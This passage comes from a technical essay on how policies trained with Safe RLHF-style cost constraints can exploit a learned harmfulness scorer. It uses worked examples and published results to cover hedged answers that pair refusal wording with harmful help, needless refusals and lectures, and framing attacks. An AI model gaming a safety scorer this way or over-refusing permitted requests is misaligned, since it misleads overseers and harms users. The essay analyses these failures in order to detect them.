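CS-RLHF, the fixed-penalty method of Pandit and colleagues, changes the training objective more abruptly. It applies a constant penalty when a batch's mean cost is above the limit and none when it is below, so the model trains on reward alone for a batch under the limit, even if some of the answers have a high cost. This avoids the slow drift of λ, but whether the penalty applies still depends on the cost model's average score for the batch.

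Making training robust to the choice of multiplier doesn't correct the cost model's scores. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* treats constrained training as optimizing for the worst multiplier in a given set. In its language-model experiment, the multiplier varies but the cost function stays the same, so the cost model's scoring errors remain.

### Three answers to one harmful prompt

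A single error in the cost model can change what training favours. In an invented example, a user asks for help with something harmful, and the policy can give one of three answers. One is a hedged answer that surrounds harmful help with cautious language, and the cost model wrongly rates it as acceptable.

| Answer | Reward | Measured cost | True cost | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
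|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −2 | −8 | −8 | −1.2 | 2.0 | **6.0** |
| Hedged harmful answer | 3 | −1 | 4 | 3.1 | **3.5** | 4.0 |
| Openly harmful answer | 4 | 5 | 5 | **3.5** | 1.5 | −1.0 |

The last three columns give $R - \lambda C$ with the measured cost, and bold marks the winner. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ would not change the order. The hedged answer beats the openly harmful one when

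$$3 + \lambda > 4 - 5\lambda, \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda > \tfrac{1}{6},$$

and it beats the refusal when

$$3 + \lambda > -2 + 8\lambda, \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda < \tfrac{5}{7}.$$

It therefore wins for every λ between about 0.17 and 0.71. The openly harmful answer wins below that range, and the refusal wins above it.

With true costs, the hedged answer would score $3 - 4\lambda$. It would beat the openly harmful answer only for λ above 1 and the refusal only for λ below 5/12, so it could never score highest. The openly harmful answer would score highest for λ up to 6/13 (about 0.46), and the refusal would score highest above that. The cost model's error creates a range of λ in which the hedged answer scores highest, and it raises the multiplier needed to make refusal the best choice.

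If this were the only prompt and there were no KL penalty, the best policy under a limit of −3 would give the hedged answer 71% of the time and refuse otherwise, because 0.71 × (−1) + 0.29 × (−8) is about −3. Its true mean cost would be about +0.6, far over the limit. With a correct cost model, the best policy would give the openly harmful answer 38% of the time and refuse otherwise. That is still a lot of harm, and the limit allows it because refusals offset harmful answers in the average. The scoring error nearly doubles the rate of harmful answers.

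A limit of 0 makes the error worse. The hedged answer's measured cost is one point below this limit, which leaves room for some openly harmful answers. The best policy gives those one time in six and the hedged answer the rest of the time. It never refuses, and its measured mean cost is exactly 0.

In real training, many prompts determine λ together, and λ may never settle. The example still shows why a team should record λ throughout training. A harmful answer may score highest only when λ is within a certain range, and a check of the final policy will not reveal whether λ passed through that range earlier.

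### What the KL penalty limits

Training on a learned scorer can end in nonsensical text if nothing limits it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes such text as the typical sign of overoptimization. The KL penalty strongly discourages an exploit that is rare in the reference policy, but only weakly discourages one that is already common there.

Safe RLHF adds half of the penalty to the reward and half to the cost. After the division by $1+\lambda$, the penalty on the combined score has a constant weight of $\beta/2$, which is 0.05 with the published settings. For a fixed λ, the policy that maximizes the penalized score is

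$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda\, C(x,y)}{(1+\lambda)\,\beta/2}\right).$$

Training multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's combined score. With a weight of 0.05, a one-point lead over another answer multiplies the odds between them by $e^{20}$, or almost 500 million.

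In the three-answer example, the hedged answer scores exactly one point higher than the refusal at λ = 0.5, after the division. Suppose the reference policy gives the hedged answer 1% of the time. Raising this to nearly 100% produces a KL distance of about 4.6 and a penalty of 0.23 points. The gain is at least one point, so the penalty does not prevent the change.

Training usually stops long before it reaches this optimum, so the formula shows which way training pushes the policy, but not where the policy will end up. Sampling is a separate limit, because training can only reinforce answers that the policy produces. If the reference policy would give an answer once in a billion tries, the policy is unlikely ever to produce it during training.

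The theory also shows how scoring errors and a weak penalty make each other worse. Wachi and colleagues derive an upper bound on how far a policy can break the true safety limit when it appears to meet the measured one. The bound grows exponentially with the scorers' uncertainty multiplied by $2/\beta$. With β at 0.1, a combined uncertainty of 0.1 contributes a factor of about 7, and an uncertainty of 0.5 contributes a factor of about 22,000. A larger λ gives uncertainty about safety more weight in the bound. The bound applies to their method, under simplifying assumptions about the scorers, and real violations may be much smaller.

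#### Evidence from reward models

Most experiments on the KL penalty use a single reward model and no cost limit. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), however, used a separate "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true quality and found that, at a given KL distance from the starting policy, changing the penalty's weight did not change the gold score. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping training sooner would.

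These results are compatible because a penalty can keep a long run from moving the policy too far, even if it doesn't make the policy any better at a given distance. In the scaling experiments, the gap between the training score and the gold score was larger with a penalty, though according to the paper, this result may depend heavily on training settings.

A stronger KL penalty also limits useful changes. *ODIN* (2024), which studies reward models that favour long answers, found that a larger KL weight prevented excessive length but kept the policy close to its starting point and lowered its win score. This suggests that in constrained training, a stronger penalty can slow exploitation but is likely to reduce the intended gains in helpfulness and safety too.

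#### Resetting the reference policy

Safe RLHF's resets of the reference policy weaken the penalty by an amount that can be estimated. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that $k$ runs with a penalty of $\beta$ and resets between them should have the same optimum as one run with a penalty of $\beta/k$. By that argument, three rounds at 0.1 allow about as much drift as one round at 0.033. The argument assumes the scores stay the same, but Dai and colleagues trained new scorers on new annotations in every round.

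More drift does not necessarily lead to more exploitation. In the experiments on resets, the training score roughly matched the argument's prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets than in a single run. The paper's explanation is that the result depends on the path training takes, which a calculation of the optimum does not include.

#### Extreme scores

The KL penalty is weakest when a few answers have extremely wrong scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that KL regularization does not mitigate heavy-tailed reward errors, where very large errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. A limit on average cost has the same weakness. Suppose the cost model gives some odd string a cost of −1,000, and the reference policy would write it once in a million answers. A policy that wrote it once in a hundred answers would lower the average cost by about 10, enough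 to meet almost any limit, while its KL distance from the reference policy would be only about 0.08.

No one has shown that Safe RLHF's cost models have errors of this kind. In later rounds, Dai and colleagues added a small penalty on large scores, which should make such errors less likely. A team can check for them by looking at the lowest scores in every batch as well as the mean.

### What supervised data and clipping limit

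Dai and colleagues also kept training the policy on example answers from the Alpaca dataset, which has 52,000 instructions with responses. This supervised loss raises the probability of those responses, which helps preserve fluent language and full answers to everyday requests. It also works against refusals of similar requests. The loss's gradient is not divided by $1+\lambda$, so it stays at full strength when λ is high.

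This loss offers little protection on harmful prompts. Alpaca-7B learned from the same dataset and still gave many harmful answers. The weight on the loss also fell from 8 in the first round to 1 in the third, so it had less influence on the policy in the later rounds, when the cost limit was stricter.

Clipping limits the size of each policy update. PPO compares a token's new probability with its probability before the update. With a clip range of 0.1, a change beyond about 10% in the favoured direction doesn't improve the training objective any further in that update. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* notes that PPO's limit on the change from one policy to the next also slows the policy's movement away from its starting point. But many small updates can still add up to a large change, and each can favour the same misjudged answer.

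The equations that Dai and colleagues published clip the reward and cost terms separately, using the same minimum for both, and then subtract the cost loss. The subtraction reverses the sign of the cost term, so the minimum no longer limits it in the direction that training pushes it. The policy can keep gaining by making a low-cost token more likely, even after its probability has risen by more than 10%. Combining the two advantages before clipping avoids this problem. The equations alone do not show which version produced the published policies, so anyone reimplementing the method should check their own code.

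Clipping can also apply to the scores. *ODIN* describes reward clipping, which ignores reward beyond a set value, as a way to reduce the gain from gaming a scorer. The equivalent for cost is a floor, which makes necessary refusals less attractive as well as unnecessary ones. If every cost below −4 counts as −4, the refusal in the earlier harmless example beats the useful answer only when λ is above 5/2, instead of 5/6. But on the harmful prompt, the hedged answer beats the refusal until λ reaches 5/3, instead of 5/7.

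## Refusals and empty answers that earn a low cost

Refusing is the easiest way for a policy to earn a low cost. A useful, harmless answer is different for every question, but a sentence such as "I can't help with that" fits almost any prompt, so training that makes it more likely on one prompt tends to make it more likely on others.

A bare refusal is short, and the training algorithm can assign credit for a low cost more easily across ten tokens than across three hundred. The KL penalty does little to discourage refusals if the reference policy already refuses some of the time.

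Dai and colleagues also kept helpfulness out of the safety judgements used to train the cost model, so a bare refusal gets a "safe" label on nearly every prompt, and other responses rarely rank above it for harmlessness.

A scorer trained only on harmlessness may even prefer unhelpful answers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers trained preference models, which serve as reward models, on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Models trained only on harmlessness data did significantly worse than chance at predicting which of two answers people found more helpful. The two kinds of data came from different prompts, but a change of prompts alone should push accuracy towards 50%, not below it.

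The plain refusals in the audit before training will show whether a particular cost model gives refusals a low cost. Pandit and colleagues printed a refusal with a high score, which is a reason not to assume that it does, though a faulty setup may explain that score.

### Four kinds of low-cost answer

When a user asks for help with a serious crime, the model is meant to refuse. Dai and colleagues give several examples of Beaver-v3 refusing a prompt that an earlier version answered harmfully.

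Refusing a harmless request is a failure, but there is little evidence that cost-model training causes such refusals. Wachi and colleagues complain of unhelpful answers, but Dai and colleagues published no refusal rates. The best measurements come from models that had other kinds of safety training.

A policy can also lecture the user or change the subject. When Dai and colleagues asked Beaver-v3 about murder weapons, it declined, explained that the authorities confiscate weapons used in crimes, and recommended a crisis centre. When they asked for the advantages of restricting access to education, it argued against restriction. Beaver-v2 had answered that question, and they counted its answer as a successful attack, though a student preparing for a debate might have good reasons to ask. These two examples show that the behaviour occurs under cost-model training, but not how often.

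Degenerate text, such as a looping phrase or fluent sentences with no content, could also score as harmless because it gives no one any help. Dai and colleagues report no cases of this, but they sampled with a repetition penalty of 1.2, which suppresses looping by making tokens less likely once they have appeared.

### How much weight on cost is too much

When Dai and colleagues tested their seven fixed weights against the adaptive multiplier, GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with Alpaca-7B's, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

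| Fixed weight on cost | Cost's share of the total weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.5 | 1%, 33% | Helpfulness improved at the expense of harmlessness |
| 1, 2 | 50%, 67% | Smaller improvements than with Safe RLHF |
| 5, 10, 100 | 83%, 91%, 99% | Harmlessness improved at the expense of helpfulness |

"Safe RLHF" argues for an adaptive λ, the weight on the harmfulness cost, because it falls once the policy meets the limit, so training stops pushing for more harmlessness than the limit requires. The paper reports that this happened in the third round, when the policy was already safe enough and training mostly maintained its harmlessness. Human judges also rated the final policy 364 Elo points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness, equivalent to winning about 89% of comparisons, which a policy that refused nearly everything could hardly have done.

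The sweep is weaker evidence about refusals. Policies trained with high weights may have lost helpfulness by refusing, lecturing or giving vaguer answers, and the win rates do not distinguish these. When judging harmlessness, GPT-4 was also instructed to favour safe answers that gave more helpful information, so the harmlessness score already penalised bare refusals somewhat. Dai and colleagues give no separate results for harmless requests, where over-refusal would show.

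An adaptive λ also cannot help if the limit itself demands refusals. Suppose that useful, harmless answers cost −2 on average and refusals cost −8. A policy that answers every request usefully and harmlessly has a mean cost of −2, which breaks a limit of −3. λ will keep rising until the policy's scores change, and the simplest change is to refuse one request in six:

$$\tfrac{5}{6}(-2) + \tfrac{1}{6}(-8) = -3.$$

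Before choosing a limit, a team should use the cost model to score good answers to harmless prompts. If the answers' mean cost is above the limit, the constraint penalizes the behaviour the team wants.

### Evasive models before Safe RLHF

The problem is older than separate cost models. Many of Anthropic's early RLHF policies, which were trained against a single preference model for both helpfulness and harmlessness, gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive. They recommended therapy and professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

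The researchers blamed over-optimization of harmlessness and the way they had collected their data. In red-teaming conversations, crowdworkers chose the more harmful of two responses so that they could keep probing for weaknesses. The model could therefore learn from the data what to avoid, but beyond the first turn it could learn almost nothing about how to respond well to a harmful request. The policy's harmlessness scores were in the upper tail of the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed within the usual range. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. The researchers also planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response instead, hoping to train what they called a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and tries to dissuade the user.

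Safe RLHF's annotators rank all of a prompt's three to six answers, which avoids that flaw. But if none of them is a thoughtful refusal, the cost model cannot learn from the ranking to give such refusals a lower cost.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to stop their assistant from being evasive. Their earlier assistant could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request, which they attributed to crowdworkers rewarding evasion. In the new method, a model criticises and rewrites its own harmful answers according to about ten written principles. A model then compares pairs of answers under the same principles, and a preference model learns from these comparisons and from human judgements of helpfulness. The resulting assistant still refuses unethical requests but explains its objections, and crowdworkers judged it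 less harmful than earlier models at a given level of helpfulness.

The crowdworkers also had new instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. Bai and colleagues say that this narrowed the gap in harmlessness scores between a model trained only for helpfulness and one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. A refusal's cost therefore depends partly on the instructions that annotators receive.

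*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends Safe RLHF to models that also process images, requires annotators to rate a simple refusal 0 for harmlessness unless it offers a meaningful next step, a suggestion or an attempt to reduce harm. Only thorough, well-reasoned responses may receive a 2 or 3. These rules remove the advantage of an empty refusal, but they make the harmlessness score partly a measure of helpfulness, which Safe RLHF had tried to keep separate. They also favour long explanations, so a policy could replace its bare refusals with lectures.

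### What happened during Beam's safety training

The most informative recent figures come from Beam, an open-weight language model from the company Reflection. Its judge, which is a language model rather than a learned cost model, labels each response as answered, refused or pivoted. A pivot helps with a goal other than the one the user asked about, for example by offering safety resources. To pass, a response must answer a harmless request and refuse or pivot on a harmful one.

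According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the pass rate rose by 8.3% on harmful requests and fell by 10.5% on harmless ones during reinforcement learning. Reflection then trained the released model to imitate both this safety-trained model and a second one trained for general capability. During that stage, the pass rate fell by 4.4% on harmful requests and rose by 9.9% on harmless ones. All four figures are relative changes, not percentage points. In the following table, the last row shows the published rates, and the other two rows are estimates calculated backwards from them.

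| Stage | Harmful requests refused or pivoted | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | about 86% | about 83% |
| After reinforcement learning | about 93% | about 74% |
| Released model | 88.9% | 81.5% |

In this evaluation, a clarifying question also passes on a harmless request, and incoherent text always fails. On these estimates, the failure rate on harmless requests rose from about 17% to 26% during reinforcement learning, and the later stage removed most of the increase.

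This happened even though the judge failed every refusal of a harmless request, which an ordinary cost model doesn't penalize. The mix of prompts is a plausible cause. Training used five harmful requests for every harmless one, so a policy that always refused would pass 83% of the time. But the published figures don't separate the effect of this ratio from that of the rest of the training.

Model size also mattered. In earlier versions, replacing a safety-trained 100-billion-parameter model with a 501-billion-parameter one trained on the same data cut over-refusal by 48.7%, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. A 7-billion-parameter policy like Safe RLHF's may well be less accurate at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

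The released model over-refuses mostly on sensitive subjects. In the safety test, it answered 87.7% of clearly harmless requests but only 70.8% of permissible requests in grey areas. On 100,000 prompts from a public collection of real conversations, it refused 2.3% and pivoted on 1.1%, rates similar to those of other open-weight models. Testing only on everyday prompts would have missed most of the problem.

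In those everyday results, the published categories add up to 99.2% of Beam's responses, but to at least 99.8% for each of the twelve other models. The missing responses could include incoherent ones, for which the judge has a separate label, but Reflection published no breakdown.

### Rewarding the content of a refusal

A bare refusal earns little under OpenAI's safe-completion training, in which Yuan and colleagues reward the product of safety, $s$, and helpfulness, $h$:

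$$r = h \cdot s, \qquad 0 \le h, s \le 1.$$

A response can get a high $h$ by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering relevant alternatives. Suppose a bare refusal and a refusal with a useful alternative both have $s = 1$, but the first has $h = 0.1$ and the second has $h = 0.5$. Their rewards are 0.1 and 0.5. Safety cannot exceed 1, so making an answer emptier when it already has $s = 1$ can only lower its reward. Under $R - \lambda C$, however, making an answer emptier may reduce $\lambda C$ by more than it reduces $R$.

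To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. They graded responses to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve legitimate or harmful ends, and about equally safe on the others. Its safe responses to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. The helpfulness gains on harmless and dual-use prompts were small.

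The scale partly explains the large gain. A bare refusal scores 1, safety education scores 2, and concrete alternatives can score 3, so a model that stops giving bare refusals scores higher even if it still declines every malicious request. The higher score reflects better refusals, but it is weak evidence of how often the model refuses harmless requests.

Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's safety policy reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. Neither model used a cost model with a constraint, so the experiment doesn't show whether safe completions would do better than Safe RLHF. Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores also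 doesn't protect against missed harm, because a harmful answer that the safety scorer passes can earn the full reward.

Developers can also improve refusals after training. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests it refuses.

### When more refusals are the right result

A policy can refuse more often without gaming the cost model. Alpaca-7B gave harmful answers to about half of the evaluation prompts, so a policy that corrects this should refuse far more often. When it refuses a clearly harmful request, the low cost is accurate because the refusal does little harm. A change in the prompts can also raise the refusal rate. Safe RLHF's later rounds included red-teaming prompts, so a good policy could refuse more often in those rounds without having become more cautious.

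The refusal of a harmless request may be correctly labelled as harmless. If someone asks for a potato recipe and the policy declines, nobody is harmed, so a cost below 0 is correct. The problem is then that the score is too far below 0, that the cost limit requires such low scores, or that reward has too little weight. Relabelling the refusal as harmful would train the cost model on a false label.

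Some refusals do cause harm. If a user asks whether undercooked kidney beans are dangerous, careful judges might call a refusal harmful because it leaves the user at risk. If the cost model gives that refusal a cost of −8, the policy is exploiting the model's failure to detect harm, just as it would with a dangerous answer. Annotators need a rule for such cases because Safe RLHF's harm categories mostly concern what an answer contains, not what it leaves out.

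### How to tell over-refusal from caution

The most direct test uses pairs of similarly worded prompts on the same subject, one harmless and one harmful. The team gives them to the reference policy and to each saved version of the trained policy. If refusals of harmful requests rise from 40% to 95% while refusals of harmless ones stay near 3%, training has worked as intended. If refusals of harmless requests rise to 30% as well, the policy is probably responding to the subject rather than the harm. With independent samples, distinguishing a 5% refusal rate from a 10% rate takes about 435 harmless prompts per policy.

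XSTest's harmless prompts are easy for many newer models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a harder set of 1,100 harmless prompts that look dangerous in *FalseReject*. A fixed group of models refused an average of 40% of these prompts, compared with 12% of XSTest's. The researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had refused, so the set is good for comparing versions of a policy but overstates how often users would be refused.

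Searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" misses subtle refusals. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to sort responses into direct refusal, safe partial compliance and full compliance. The partial category matters because DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5% of the prompts on a yes-or-no count but gave at least partial help on 99.7%. Pivots also need their own category and human checks. In Reflection's validation of its judge on 600 responses, annotators agreed well on whether a response answered the request, but less well on whether the rest were refusals or pivots.

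Measuring helpfulness among safe answers helps catch responses that technically answer but say almost nothing. A scorer other than the training reward model should rate these answers, and the team should report the share with the lowest score as well as the mean. Because the measure excludes unsafe answers, two policies may be scored on different prompts, so a fair comparison uses only the prompts that both answered safely.

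Response length and diversity are easy to track, but neither is conclusive. Bare refusals shorten responses, but lectures lengthen them, and Beaver-v3's refusal to discuss murder weapons runs to more than 100 words. The average length can stay the same while useful answers disappear, so the full distribution is more informative. A loss of diversity is normal because reinforcement learning usually narrows a model's output. Increasingly similar responses to unrelated prompts do point to a stock refusal, for example when a growing share open with the same ten words.

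Finally, the team can plot the refusal rate on a fixed set of harmless prompts against λ throughout training. The policy takes many updates to respond to a change in λ, so the team should also compare each refusal rate with earlier values of λ. If refusals rise and fall with λ, the weight on cost is the likely cause. If they remain high after λ has fallen, the policy may rarely sample a useful answer, or the reward model may not favour one. Because λ and the refusal rate can also drift for unrelated reasons, short runs from the same saved policy, with λ fixed at a different value in each, give a cleaner test.

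The same prompts can show whether the policy depends on refusals to meet the cost limit. In the earlier example, the mean cost is −3 across all responses but −2 without the unnecessary refusals, so the policy meets the limit only because it refuses one harmless request in six.

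## Harmful answers that the cost model scores as harmless

A harmful answer that the cost model misses can have a low measured cost, as a refusal does, but it can also give users what they asked for and so earn a high reward. The closest published case comes from Dai and colleagues, who attacked their own policies before the second and third rounds of training. They sorted the successful attacks into four types and called the first "partial harmfulness".

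### Answers that refuse and help at once

A partially harmful answer either refuses a request but supplies harmful information anyway, or supplies the information first and then condemns it. Dai and colleagues give an example from Beaver-v1, the policy after the first round. The answer opens with a refusal, discusses the forbidden subject in general terms, then refuses again and suggests talking about ethics instead. Safe RLHF's guidelines classify this answer as harmful despite the refusals.

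Pandit and colleagues show a similar answer from a Safe RLHF policy to a question about financial crime. The answer first warns that the activity is illegal, then gives advice on how to do it.

Training could favour these answers for the same reason it could favour the hedged answer in the earlier three-answer example. The harmful information is likely to raise the reward, and the refusal wording may bring the cost below 0.

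However, neither paper reports the cost scores of these answers, so the claim that the policies were exploiting the cost model is only an inference. The first round required a mean cost of at most 0, so Beaver-v1 could meet the limit while giving some answers that scored well above 0. The printed answer may be one of those.

Dai and colleagues instead explain partial harmfulness as an intermediate state that the policy reaches while training improves helpfulness and harmlessness together. This may mean that the policy has learned to refuse but not yet to leave out the information.

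The cost scores would help decide between these explanations. Further training against the same cost model should make partially harmful answers rarer if they score above 0, but could make them more common if they score well below 0. Beaver-v3's answer to the same prompt contains no harmful information, which fits the idea of an intermediate state. But by then Dai and colleagues had also trained new cost models on newer answers and added prompts from successful attacks to the training set, so Beaver-v3 may have trained on this prompt. Dai and colleagues do not report how often each type of attack succeeded, so we cannot tell whether partial harmfulness became rarer overall.

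### Why refusal wording can look safe

To learn that a refusal can contain harm, a cost model needs training examples of harmful refusals. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, looked for them in two datasets used to train guard models. They counted the responses to harmful prompts:

| Type of response and its label | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
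| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance, harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

WildGuardMix has no harmful refusals, and GR-Train has 114 among its 19,750 refusals (0.58%). Feng and colleagues attribute the imbalance to a common way of building such datasets, in which models with safety training write the harmless responses, often by refusing, and models without it write the harmful ones.

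On these counts, a scorer that labeled every refusal harmless and everything else harmful would match 89% of the labels in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train. Also checking the content of refusals would raise its accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points on GR-Train and not at all on WildGuardMix. A scorer can therefore learn to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety and still do well on test data with the same imbalance.

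Feng and colleagues found that adding refusal wording to harmful responses, without changing the harmful content, switched some guards' verdicts from harmful to harmless. Two guards trained on data from a third dataset, Aegis2, were much less affected. Aegis2's developers had added 5,200 synthetic safe responses, many of which explain the harm, offer other help or redirect the conversation. This supports the explanation that training data causes these errors, although the guards also differ in other ways. Feng and colleagues also propose repairing a guard by disabling small parts of its network.

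These experiments tested fixed guard models on text that the researchers had edited. Nobody trained a policy against the guards, so the results show that a scorer can have this weakness, but not that reinforcement learning will exploit it.

Safe RLHF's data may be less lopsided, because in each round the harmless and harmful answers came from the same policy. But the first cost model learned from Alpaca-7B's answers. If Alpaca-7B rarely combined a refusal with harmful information, that cost model had few examples of the combination. Beaver-v1 then wrote answers for the second round's data, so annotators could label its partially harmful answers. Dai and colleagues do not report how many refusals received each label. A team can count these refusals in its own data by adding a refusal label to its existing safety labels.

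### Other possible routes

#### Missing alarming words

Pandit and colleagues claim that the original Safe RLHF cost model can miss harmful answers that contain no alarming words, but none of the scores they print shows this. Nearly all their examples are harmless answers with high scores, and the original model also gave a high score to the harmful one. It missed no harmful answers in their sample of Safe RLHF's test data, though its cut-off may have been too strict.

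It is still plausible that the cost model scores some harmful answers as harmless. In one successful attack, Beaver-v1 wrote a short program that judged people's fitness for office by race. The harm lies mostly in what the program does, so a scorer that relies on alarming words could miss it, but Dai and colleagues give no cost score for this answer. Dangerous factual errors are even harder to detect. The cost model could flag a boiling time for kidney beans that leaves the toxin intact only if it had learned the correct time.

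#### Fictional and educational framing

Role-play was another of the four types of attack that succeeded against the Safe RLHF policies. Dai and colleagues attribute its success to language models' general tendency to follow instructions. Their examples show that a policy can give a harmful answer when a request is framed as role-play, but they again give no cost scores, so the examples don't show that the cost model misses the harm.

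In the few published examples with scores, the cost model detected the harm. Pandit and colleagues print two harmful answers from their own policy, one to a hypothetical question and one to a fictional scenario. Their cost model scored them 0.92 and 0.89, far above its cut-off of 0.5, even though the first opened with a caution. The policy gave both answers anyway. For educational framing, Pandit and colleagues describe only false alarms, in which questions that contain alarming words but have a legitimate purpose are blocked.

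Whether a framed answer counts as missed harm also depends on the labelling rule. Pandit and colleagues label answers without regard to the user's purpose. If the rule included purpose, a scene in a novel might correctly be labelled safe, and its low cost would not be an error.

#### Harm in long answers and conversations

Safe RLHF's cost model gives each answer a single score, so one harmful sentence in a long, otherwise harmless answer may have little effect on the score. Neither Dai et al. nor Pandit et al. tested this. Both groups trained their cost models with a maximum length of 512 tokens, so the models' accuracy on longer texts is unknown.

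Harm can also build up over a conversation in which each answer looks harmless on its own. Safe RLHF was designed for single-turn conversations. Pandit and colleagues tried five multi-turn attacks, of which three succeeded against the Safe RLHF policy and two against their own policy. They report no cost scores, and five attacks are too few to compare the two policies.

#### Finding the route for a particular answer

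When judges find a harmful answer with a low cost, the team can remove the cautious wording, leave the harmful content unchanged and score the answer again. If the cost rises above 0, the cautious wording was keeping it down. Removing a neutral passage of similar length provides a control, since any cut might change the cost. For a long answer, the team can also score the harmful passage by itself. These edits help explain one error, but they do not show whether training made such errors more common.

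### Other explanations for a low score

A harmful answer with a low cost can have several causes other than exploitation.

Some of the labels may be wrong. Dai and colleagues accepted batches of annotations with 90% agreement, so roughly one label in ten could be wrong by their standard. Annotators might also make the same mistake repeatedly, for example by reading the refusal at the start of an answer and overlooking the harm further down. The error would then be in the data, and the cost model would be reproducing its labels correctly. Relabelling a sample of refusals would reveal such mistakes.

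The prompts may differ from those in the cost model's training data, and a cost model can misjudge an unfamiliar subject whichever policy writes the answer. The rate of harmful answers does vary with the prompts. Human judges found 2.45% of Beaver-v3's answers harmful on Safe RLHF's evaluation prompts. In tests by Pandit and colleagues, judges found 43% of a Safe RLHF policy's answers harmful on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public jailbreak benchmark. The judges and possibly the policies also differed between the two tests, and neither figure measures how much of the harm the cost model missed.

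Weak optimization is another possible explanation, because the reference policy may already have given the same answer and training may not have changed it. Pandit and colleagues also tested a policy trained with the original cost model but their own objective. On JailbreakBench, 32.5% of its answers were harmful, compared with 43% under the original objective. Both policies were trained with the same cost model, so its errors alone cannot explain all of the original policy's harmful answers. However, the difference is only 21 answers, and another training run could give a different result.

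Finally, a limit on average cost allows some harm. If the scores behave like the probabilities described earlier, about 27% of answers with a cost of −1 are harmful, so even an accurate cost model will give some harmful answers that score. These answers are evidence of a problem with the scores only if they are clearly more common than 27%.

### A test for exploitation

The team can separate exploitation from these other causes by checking whether a growing share of the answers scored below 0 are harmful as training proceeds. For a fixed set of harmful prompts, it can sample several answers to each from the reference policy and from every saved version of the trained policy, then score them all with the same frozen cost model. Human judges then label the answers that score below 0 without knowing which policy produced them.

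The harmful share of low-cost answers can change very differently from the missed-harm rate, as an invented example with 1,000 answers at each stage shows:

| | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, passed | Harmless, flagged | Missed-harm rate | Harmful share of low-cost answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 450 | 50 | 450 | 50 | 10% | 10% |
| Training only removes flagged answers | 0 | 100 | 900 | 0 | 100% | 10% |
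| Training makes the policy safer overall | 20 | 20 | 940 | 20 | 50% | 2% |
| Training favours missed harm | 20 | 300 | 670 | 10 | 94% | 31% |

The missed-harm rate rises in all three outcomes because training removes most of the harm that the cost model can detect. Lee and colleagues saw a similar effect in most of their runs with the Jev judge. The share of low-cost answers that are harmful, shown in the last column, rises only when training favours missed harm over other low-cost answers. The team should still report the number of missed harmful answers, because it doubles in the second row while that share stays at 10%.

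Pooling harmless and harmful prompts can distort the share of harmful answers among those the cost model scores as harmless. Before training, harmful prompts may produce few answers that score as harmless. As training removes the flagged answers, more of the answers scored as harmless come from these prompts, so the pooled share can rise even if it has not risen for any single prompt. Calculating the share for each prompt and then averaging over the same prompts at every stage avoids this.

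Label noise and unfamiliar prompts also affect the reference policy's answers, so by themselves they should not make the share rise during training, though they can create the errors that training later exploits. Harmful answers left over from the reference policy should not make the share rise either. A limit on average cost still allows some harm, and the team can account for this by repeating the comparison within narrow bands of cost. If the share rises within a band, the scores have become less reliable for the policy's current answers.

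A rising share could also come from the reward model, which may give high scores to harmful help with or without the cost model. Training a control model on reward alone would show how much the share rises without pressure to lower the cost. Detecting a small difference between versions of the model takes hundreds of independent answers from each.

### What the published figures suggest

Neither Dai and colleagues nor Pandit and colleagues ran this test, but their figures allow two rough checks.

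Safe RLHF's results allow a rough estimate of how many answers with costs below 0, the range that counts as harmless, were actually harmful at the start and end of training. The first cost model got 4.4% of its test labels wrong. If it was equally likely to be wrong about harmful and harmless answers, about 5% of the starting model Alpaca-7B's low-cost answers were harmful. For the final model, Beaver-v3, the share was at most about 2.5%, based on how few of its answers judges found harmful and assuming that nearly all its answers had low costs. These estimates show no increase over the three rounds of training. Exploitation could still have occurred within a round, because each new cost model may have corrected errors that training had exploited in the previous round.

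The second check uses the two policies and two cost models that Pandit and colleagues compared on 1,000 prompts. The table gives the share of passed answers that humans judged harmful.

| Policy that wrote the answers | Original cost model | Replacement cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 8.5% (8 of 94) | 9.2% (72 of 786) |
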